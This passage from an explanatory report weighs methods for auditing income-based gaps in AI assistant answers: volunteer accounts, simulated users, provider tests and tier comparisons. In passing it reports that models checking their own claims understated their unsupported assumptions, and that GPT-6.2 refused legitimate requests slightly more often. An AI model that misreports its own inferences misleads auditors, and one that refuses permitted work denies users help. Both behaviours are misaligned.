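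The tasks explain part of this, because nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making something up, and the judge counted invented details as unsupported even when the task required them. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27 per cent for concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, to 59 per cent for imaginative ones, such as describing the apartment. The figures therefore do not measure how often an assistant invents facts about its real users.

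The experiment is still relevant to an income audit because a description of someone's apartment implies what they can afford. A tester who leaves income out of a profile can't assume the model treats income as unknown. The models also made more unsupported claims about people who fit occupational or demographic stereotypes than about people who defied them (45 against 37 per cent). A simulated poor user built from stereotypes may therefore prompt more assumptions than a real poor user would.

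Auditors may not be able to rely on a model's own account of what it has assumed. Sun and colleagues had each model check its own claims, and the small model Qwen3-8B classed 13 per cent as unsupported, while the judge classed 49 per cent that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, although with so few models this pattern could be due to chance.

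Wrong assumptions can also persist. In a pilot with two invented people, nine of the 12 models steadily added inferred details to a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation, and some hardly ever removed one. The researchers had told the models to keep earlier details, so a commercial product might behave differently.

### Asking 800 people to use their own accounts

Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants pasted 13 questions into their own accounts, each in a new chat, and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers asked ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their standing instructions.

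Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, on subjects including films, restaurants, credit cards and California neighbourhoods for buying a house. Two others were multiple-choice questions from a medical exam set, and another two asked whether a short statement was ethically acceptable. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any account.

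On all nine recommendation questions, the answers varied more between users' accounts than between repeated stateless tests. Patagonia appeared in 91 per cent of the answers about companies in the stateless tests but 37 per cent of those in users' accounts, and Tesla fell from 93 to 35 per cent.

The researchers then tried to reproduce this variation with three kinds of simulated user, each made by adding text before the question.

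| Simulated user | Text added before the question | Recommendations compared with real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random history | A random conversation from WildChat, the public collection of chats | Less varied |
| Relevant history | One of the 100 WildChat conversations most similar to the question | Less varied |
| Profile | An invented description of the user | Usually more varied |

On one of the medical questions, real accounts received all four possible answers. Only the profiles produced a similar spread, and they got the correct answer more often than real accounts did.

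The profiles came closest to real accounts in how much the answers varied, but they didn't necessarily produce the same answers. Each profile combined a random description with five random statements, so one simulated user could be both a serving mayor and retired. An income audit would need profiles whose jobs, rents and worries fit together.

Background information can also make answers less accurate. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 514 exam questions, its scores with simulated users were consistently lower than in any of the stateless tests. They did not repeat this test with real accounts because of the cost.

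The study has several limits for an income audit. The researchers didn't compare income groups or use blind raters to compare the quality of the recommendations. Both models date from 2024. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account. The study also had no group with new, empty accounts, so some of the difference between the two settings may come from the product's own instructions and tools rather than the user's history.

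### Using volunteers to compare incomes

An auditor could repeat the study with richer and poorer volunteers on the same payment plan. The questions about credit cards and neighbourhoods would be a good start, because the user's income could plausibly affect the answers. The auditor could also add a question about a withheld deposit.

Each volunteer should ask the question once with memory on and once with it off. Suppose that, with memory off, 60 per cent of both richer and poorer volunteers get a draft letter to the landlord. With memory on, the share rises to 70 per cent for richer volunteers and falls to 55 per cent for poorer ones. The 15-point gap appears only with memory on, so stored information is the likely cause.

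Such a gap would be hard to classify as either a difference in treatment or a difference in requests, because the assistant would be answering identical questions differently based on what each person had said in earlier conversations. To learn which stored details mattered, the auditor would need volunteers to share their saved notes. Wang and colleagues made sharing optional and paid ChatGPT users an extra 40 cents for it.

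Relying on volunteers also limits the size of the audit. If 400 richer and 400 poorer people each ask a question once, and about half of the answers include a draft letter, the audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points between the groups, and would often miss a smaller one. Asking the same people to repeat the question helps less than recruiting more people, because every answer from one account draws on the same stored information.

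### Simulated users on a live platform

Simulated users let an auditor choose exactly how two accounts differ. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues opened 1,120 accounts on the social network X and had GPT-4o run them for 24 days in November 2024. GPT-4o read each post X showed an account and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

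The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of people, with realistic combinations of age, education and political views, and assigned 80 accounts to each. GPT-4o received the same description for all 80, so the accounts followed the same rules of behaviour. They then divided each set of 80 at random into four groups of 20. They left one group unchanged and, in each of the other three, changed one trait that X could see or infer. They changed the date of birth to vary age, the display name to vary gender, and the internet address to vary location. They did not vary income.

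Richer and poorer volunteers differ both in how they use a service and in the data the service holds about them. Simulated users let the auditor separate these differences by changing the data while keeping the rules of behaviour the same.

Averaged over all 14 descriptions, the changes had little effect on the mix of posts that X showed. None of the 18 average effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the changes did affect what X showed, in different directions for different kinds of user. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Morosini and colleagues consider this analysis exploratory, though their overall tests also point to real differences. An income audit that used only one kind of poorer user could produce a conclusion that doesn't hold for other poorer users.

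The researchers designed the method for feeds and tested it only on X. An account on X can react to posts without writing anything, but an account on an assistant has to send messages. If GPT-4o writes each message in response to the last reply, the two accounts' conversations will soon differ, and the auditor can't tell whether a later gap comes from the income cue or from the messages. The auditor can prevent this by sending both accounts the same scripted messages for several days, apart from the details that suggest income, and then asking the question whose answer the raters will grade. The script makes the test less realistic, because real users react to what they read.

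The other problem is how to reveal income to the assistant. X receives a user's age separately from anything the user does, but an assistant mostly learns about users' finances from what they write, which also affects what advice they seem to want. An IP address is less tied to the request, but it usually identifies a city more reliably than a neighbourhood.

### OpenAI's test on real requests

A provider can test its assistant on real user requests. Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million English requests that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, made between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They took the first message of each conversation and generated new replies to it under names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. The original users never saw these replies.

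The researchers tested six of OpenAI's models but examined quality in only one, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o graded the replies on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness and tone, and the researchers found no significant difference by gender or race.

The researchers also measured harmful stereotypes. They used GPT-4o to check pairs of replies to the same request for whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a stereotype. They then subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes to allow for chance. The resulting rate was below 0.1 per cent for random requests in every model, but it was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories.

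The researchers also hid the groups from the machine judge, GPT-4o. When they told it which reply had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels. The blinded judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with average human ratings for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names, so the results for race are less certain.

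The way the product stored the name also affected the answers. In GPT-4o mini, the rate of gender stereotypes was about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's standing instructions. The researchers published the text that ChatGPT wrapped around those instructions, so outsiders can insert any profile, including one with an income or a postcode. That text described the profile as irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the memory feature through the API, which made the setting with the larger effect harder for them to test.

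The study omitted socioeconomic status and everything after the first message, and its requests came only from paying users. Like other tests that change only the cue, it could not detect differences that arise from writing style or choice of topic. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, that information other than names probably also affects fairness.

OpenAI ran a narrower test on its GPT-5.6 models in 2026. In each conversation, the user gives a male or female name and makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o again grades the replies for harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use. That adjustment may not suit a newer model, which could show more bias on other requests. The test doesn't vary race or income,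 though a provider could easily replace the name with a job or a postcode.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Volunteers' own accounts | Simulated users | Provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real histories, but set questions | Invented histories, often in new accounts | Real requests, but OpenAI's test left out the rest of the account |
| Control | Low, because richer and poorer users differ in many ways | High | High for any detail that the provider can change |
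| Privacy | Volunteers may reveal personal details | No real person's data, unless testers borrow real chats | The provider analyses private chats |
| Independence | Researchers choose the questions and publish the results | The same, but the provider can close the accounts | The provider decides what to test and publish |

In OpenAI's study, the researchers removed personal details from the chats, had GPT-4o analyse them, and showed human raters only examples from public collections. This limited how many people read private messages, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the main results on the original requests.

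An auditor can use answers from real accounts to check simulated ones, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They have released their data for this purpose. For an income audit, the auditor could compare the answers a few hundred volunteers get with those given to simulated users with similar incomes. If the answers are similar, the auditor can run the larger experiment with simulated users.

### Blocked accounts, terms of service and access to data

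Platforms may suspend accounts they identify as automated. To avoid this, Morosini and colleagues opened their accounts gradually, added pauses like those of a person browsing, and gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed location. X still locked some accounts until the researchers confirmed an email address, but they found no evidence that this happened more in some groups than in others. An income auditor should also check for such differences, because if a provider blocked more of the poorer accounts, the remaining ones might no longer be comparable with the richer ones.

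A provider could also recognise test accounts, leave them open and treat them differently from ordinary customers' accounts. Hundreds of new accounts that ask the same question about a deposit would look unusual. Auditors can reduce this risk by varying the questions and using each account for other things before the test. They can also compare some of the results with answers from volunteers' long-standing accounts.

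Opening such accounts may break a service's terms. Morosini and colleagues had a law clinic review their plans, and they cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, an American ruling that they interpret as allowing researchers to break a platform's terms. That case was about whether breaking the terms is a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't prevent a company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract, and it has no force in other countries. An auditor needs legal advice on the terms of each assistant and the law in each country where the accounts will operate.

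Researchers can avoid test accounts by asking people for their existing data. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, people can request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT histories this way and donated them. A third of the participants lived in the United States, so the approach also worked for people outside the European Union.

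The donated files included the conversations, the notes saved to memory and a record of which model produced each reply. With files from richer and poorer people, an auditor could compare what ChatGPT had stored about each group. But the auditor couldn't tell from the files what ChatGPT would have told the same person if she had appeared to earn more. Researchers also depend on people who are willing to share their chats, because the right of access belongs to the individual.

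Wang and colleagues call on companies to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or artificial ones with a similar mix of characteristics, and to explain how their products use profiles. For an income audit, the profiles would need to include some measure of income or neighbourhood. Realistic profiles would make simulated users more convincing, but the company would still control which ones researchers received.

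## What richer and poorer people ask, and which products they use

An assistant's answer depends on what the user asked and which model replied. Experiments with fixed requests hold both constant, so they do not measure the effect of either.

### What people of different classes ask

*The AI Gap* surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Britain, who placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. The researchers counted the bottom three steps as lower class, the next four as middle class and the top three as upper class.

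Lower-class participants used chatbots less often. They were also less likely to use them for work or study and more likely to use them for entertainment. Middle- and upper-class participants used them more for writing, editing, coding, maths and data analysis, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation. Comparing average grades leaves out part of this difference, because people who rarely ask anything have few answers to grade.

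Some subjects, such as money and work, came up in every class, but with different concerns. Lower-class participants asked how to reduce a debt or whether they had to join a credit union to get a loan, while upper-class participants asked about cryptocurrency and how long to invest. One lower-class participant wanted a covering letter for a restaurant job, and one upper-class participant wanted strategies for leading a team. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common each kind of request was.

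The wording differed less than the subjects did.

| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting or similar phrase | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with a question word such as "how" | 46.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% |

Lower-class users wrote the longest prompts, which doesn't fit the idea that poorer people type bare questions and get thin answers. The researchers suggest that upper-class users need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but they found no significant difference between classes on their own measures of vocabulary. The difference in concreteness was statistically significant but tiny. The paper's abstract also links lower status to greetings and thanks, although that difference was not statistically significant.

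*The AI Gap* shows that people of different classes send different requests, but it did not grade any answers, so it does not show that requests from lower-class people get worse replies. A 27-word prompt could easily get a better answer than an 18-word one.

The researchers point out that many of the tasks higher-status people reported, such as maths and summarising, suit tests with known correct answers, while the tasks lower-status people reported depend more on human judgement. An auditor who uses only questions with an answer key will therefore test more of what richer people ask.

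*The AI Gap* also cites an earlier analysis by Daepp and Counts, which found signs of a similar divide in ChatGPT use between higher- and lower-income regions of the United States.

### A lifetime of following AI financial advice

Choukhmane and colleagues collected requests from ordinary people and estimated what the answers were worth. They surveyed 1,000 American adults and kept 952 after removing responses that were too vague or appeared to be AI-generated. Each person wrote three prompts, describing their finances, asking how much to spend over the next year, and asking how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

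The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90. For each year of a person's life, they drew a prompt at random from survey respondents of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the amounts in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the advice into sums to spend and invest. The simulation then produced that year's pay, job changes and investment returns.

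In one example, the simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The prompt came from a 25-year-old who earned about $75,000, found it hard to justify spending money and wanted to go out more. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, about 70 per cent of it in diversified share funds.

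The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economics textbooks. More than a fifth of survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but nearly everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

The researchers next ran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping everyone's luck with jobs, pay and markets the same. Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1 per cent less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who got all five right. The gap was also 4.1 per cent between women's and men's prompts, and 5.7 per cent between prompts from people who had not used AI for financial advice and those from people who had.

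The literacy gap came from the investment advice. GPT-5.2 advised the less literate group to save slightly more but to keep an average of 1.64 percentage points less of their wealth in shares, which tend to earn more over a working life. Less wealth on average isn't necessarily worse, since shares can fall sharply and a cautious person may accept a lower return to avoid that risk.

None of these figures measures the gap between rich and poor. The researchers deliberately removed most of the effect of income by matching prompts to simulated people by income and replacing the amounts. Their survey also included too few of the lowest earners.

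### Separating the prompt from the label

For gender, Choukhmane and colleagues could separate a difference in requests from a difference in treatment. They took the 83 per cent of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some prompts by women therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. In simplified form, they then estimated:

change in share of wealth in diversified funds = *a* × (a woman wrote the prompt) + *b* × (the label says "woman") + adjustments for age, income and employment

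What women wrote lowered the recommendation by an estimated 0.96 percentage points (*a*), and putting a woman's label on an identical prompt lowered it by an estimated 0.54 points (*b*). A woman's prompt with a woman's label therefore led to a recommendation 1.50 points lower than a man's prompt with a man's label. About two-thirds of that gap came from the requests and one-third from treatment.

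This split applies to gender and to one year's recommendation. The researchers did not split the literacy gap this way, and the split for income could be completely different. When they repeated the experiment with race, the labels had almost no effect, so the proportions depended on the group even within one study.

A user could not notice a gap of 1.50 points in the recommended share of wealth in equities, because that share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points when the researchers sent the same prompt five times.

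The study also has some evidence that asking differently produces better advice. When simulated people lost a job, their income fell by about half. With prompts from the survey, GPT-5.2's advice implied cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when people had enough savings to cover the loss. With a structured prompt that listed all the person's circumstances and asked for professional lifetime planning, the recommended cut was smaller and spending recovered sooner. Few users would write such a prompt, and people who have just lost their jobs need this advice most.

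### Adding up the three sources

An auditor who wants to explain the whole gap between richer and poorer users can write it as:

total gap = treatment + requests + product

In an invented example, raters grade answers from 1 to 5. Richer users all have a paid plan, and their answers average 4.10. Poorer users are all on the free plan, and their answers average 3.50. The auditor starts with the poorer users' situation and changes one part at a time.

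| Whose requests | Income cue | Plan | Average grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer users' | Poorer | Free | 3.50 | |
| Poorer users' | Richer | Free | 3.55 | 0.05 (treatment) |
| Richer users' | Richer | Free | 3.80 | 0.25 (requests) |
| Richer users' | Richer | Paid | 4.10 | 0.30 (product) |

The total gap is 0.60 points. An audit that sends fixed requests to one plan and changes only the cue would find 0.05 points, a twelfth of the total. That figure would be correct about treatment, but readers would be badly misled if they took it as a measure of how well poorer people are served.

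The parts can also have opposite signs. If the assistant took more care with poorer users, the treatment part would be negative and would offset some of the disadvantage caused by the other two.

The size of each part depends on which change the auditor makes first. Suppose the paid model is especially good at analysing long contracts, and richer users send more of those. Moving the poorer users' requests to the paid plan might raise their grade only from 3.55 to 3.75. If the auditor changes the plan before the requests, the product part is 0.20 and the requests part is 0.35, instead of 0.30 and 0.25. The total is the same, and neither order is wrong. The extra 0.10 points appear only when the paid model handles richer users' requests, so they belong to both parts.

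One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every possible order. Here, where only requests and product interact, it is 0.30 for requests and 0.25 for product. An auditor should also publish the grade for every combination, because the average doesn't show that the better model helps one group's requests more.

The requests part also needs careful interpretation, because raters would have to grade an answer about a debt and an answer about a stock portfolio on the same scale. If richer people ask harder questions, the answers they get may receive lower grades even though the assistant serves them just as well.

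### What free and paid users get

ChatGPT's plans show how large a difference in product can be. The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model for ordinary chats | Always-on agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Not offered |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Not offered |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 | Since December |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2 | Since September |

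OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users from October, and GPT-6 Sol as the model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In late November, OpenAI moved Plus and Pro subscribers to GPT-6.2 but kept Free and Go users on GPT-6 Luna, according to Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026). The price of Go comes from Thurrott's *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Enjoy Unlimited Text Chats*.

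OpenAI's pages don't always agree about the free model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still names GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna.

Free users have been able to send unlimited text messages since August 2026, but they still face limits on uploading files and images, analysing data and creating pictures. A tenant on the free plan can ask about her deposit as often as she likes, but she may have to wait before uploading another photograph of the damage. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) says that free users also get some access to deep research, which produces long reports from many web pages, but less than subscribers do. They may also see advertisements.

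Plans differ in memory too. OpenAI's *Pricing*, in a version from the time of GPT-5.5, listed limited memory for free users, longer memory for Go, expanded memory for Plus and maximum memory for Pro. If that is still the case, a user's plan can affect how the assistant treats them as well as the quality of its answers.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, also widen the gap. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations. OpenAI launched dots for Pro subscribers, and Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that Plus subscribers could now use them. A free user might get a good letter to send to the landlord, while a subscriber's dot could send the letter and follow it up, a difference that an audit would miss if it graded only the text of the answers.

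In October OpenAI extended Finances, a feature that lets people connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, to free users in the United States. This complicates income audits, because an assistant connected to a bank account doesn't have to guess a user's income from a postcode. Several years of bank transactions are much harder for testers to invent than a postcode.

A Plus subscription costs $240 a year, which is 1 per cent of an income of $24,000 and 0.16 per cent of an income of $150,000. Based on price alone, we would expect richer people to be more likely to subscribe. An auditor should still ask participants which plan they use, because some poorer people pay, some richer people don't, and an employer or university may provide an account.

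### Are the paid answers better?

In August 2026, free users had GPT-5.6 Luna and subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published that month, describes an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62 per cent less common with Luna than with an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 per cent less common with Sol.

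These figures compare each model with the older one, which makes the two plans look almost equal. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 per cent of its answers, Luna would make them in 3.8 per cent and Sol in 3.2 per cent. Free users would then get faulty answers about 19 per cent more often than subscribers, or six more in every thousand answers. The number of extra faulty answers would be larger if the older model's error rate were higher.

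The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* reports that the free model was worse in the publication's own testing, that "the quality gap is hard to miss", and that many people don't realise the plans differ. The testing was informal, without the random selection or blind raters of an audit. Both accounts can be true, since an answer can be free of factual errors and still be shallow.

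OpenAI has since replaced both models for most users. According to Schock, OpenAI's tests found that the newer GPT-6.2 made far fewer errors than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported mistakes, but had a similar error rate on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-6.2 also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. Those tests compare two paid models, so they don't show how much better either is than GPT-6 Luna.

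In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) compares free and paid tiers using three OpenAI models as stand-ins for what people on different plans would get. Scherr queried the models through the API and did not use any free or paid accounts. GPT-4o represents the old free service, GPT-5.2-chat the ordinary ChatGPT model of March 2026, and GPT-5.2-thinking the paid flagship.

Each model answered questions on 11 health topics, 20 times in each of two versions, for a total of 1,320 answers across all models. One version was neutral, and the other mentioned something that a social media influencer had done. Software scored the answers, and no human rated them.

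| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 227 | 305 | 423 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 26.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

The newer models wrote longer and more readable answers, but part of the readability difference may come from the study's design. Scherr told the models to recommend three websites in every answer. If the software counted web addresses as very long words, the addresses would have lowered the readability scores of short answers more than those of long ones.

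The answers in Scherr's study generally missed the reading level recommended for patients. Their average score was only 37, and the paper gives the recommended range as roughly 60 to 80. According to the abstract, none of the answers reached that level, but the highest score was 70.2, so at least one did.

Scherr also reports that the paid flagship had the most "bias", but the measure seems unsound. A small language model scored each answer for six kinds of bias, including religion, gender, repetition and length. Answers that scored high on one kind nearly always scored high on the others (correlations of 0.86 to 0.98). Religious bias has little to do with excessive length, so the model was probably detecting some general feature of the text. Scherr advises readers not to treat the scores as confirmed bias.

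The study shows that the model behind a plan can greatly change the length and style of health advice, but not which plan gives safer or more accurate advice. It also leaves out memory, usage limits and everything else that comes with a real account.

### A crossed design

An auditor could measure all three parts by combining the methods of *The AI Gap* and Choukhmane and colleagues, and by comparing free and paid plans. The auditor would send each request from a richer or poorer person four times, using a richer and a poorer cue on both a free and a paid account. That makes eight combinations of writer, cue and plan.

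The auditor would collect two kinds of request from each participant. One would be something the person had recently asked an assistant, which captures differences in subject. The other would be the person's own wording of a set problem, such as a landlord who won't return a deposit. Because everyone has the same problem, raters can check the answers against the same list of points, and differences in difficulty can't explain a gap in answer quality.

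Existing signs of income will be harder to remove from the requests than signs of gender were. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked people to describe their finances, 35 per cent wrote about income, and many others mentioned debts or rent. Dropping all such requests would remove the ones in which income matters most. The auditor can send those requests on both plans with their original details and leave them out of the cue comparison.

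With blind grades for all the answers, the auditor can estimate:

grade = *a* + *t* × cue + *r* × writer + *p* × plan + interactions

Each variable is 1 for a richer cue, a richer writer or a paid plan, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients *t*, *r* and *p* correspond to treatment, requests and product, and the interactions show how much each depends on the others. Because writing style stays in the request, *r* will include any difference in treatment that the assistant bases on style. That could matter, because a simple program in *The AI Gap* guessed the writer's class from the words in a prompt somewhat better than chance.

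The three parts need different amounts of data. If grades vary between people with a standard deviation of one point, the auditor needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a requests gap of 0.25 points. A treatment gap of 0.05 points is harder to detect, even though the auditor compares answers to the same request. If the difference within a pair of answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the auditor needs about 2,000 pairs. The auditor could get them by taking one request from each of the 500 people and sending it twice with each cue on each plan, which would produce 4,000 answers. The auditor would need more people if the treatment gap varied much from one request to another.

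The auditor should first run the test with memory off, so that the plans differ mainly in their models, and then repeat part of it with memory on. The auditor should also remove advertisements from the answers before raters see them, because advertisements would reveal which answers came from the free plan.

Finally, the auditor has to weight the results by the share of each income group on each plan. In the invented example, all the richer users and none of the poorer users had a paid plan, so the product part was the full 0.30 points. If 40 per cent of richer users and 10 per cent of poorer users had a paid plan, the product part would be 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.09 points. The product part could grow or shrink without any change to the models if more people in one group subscribed.
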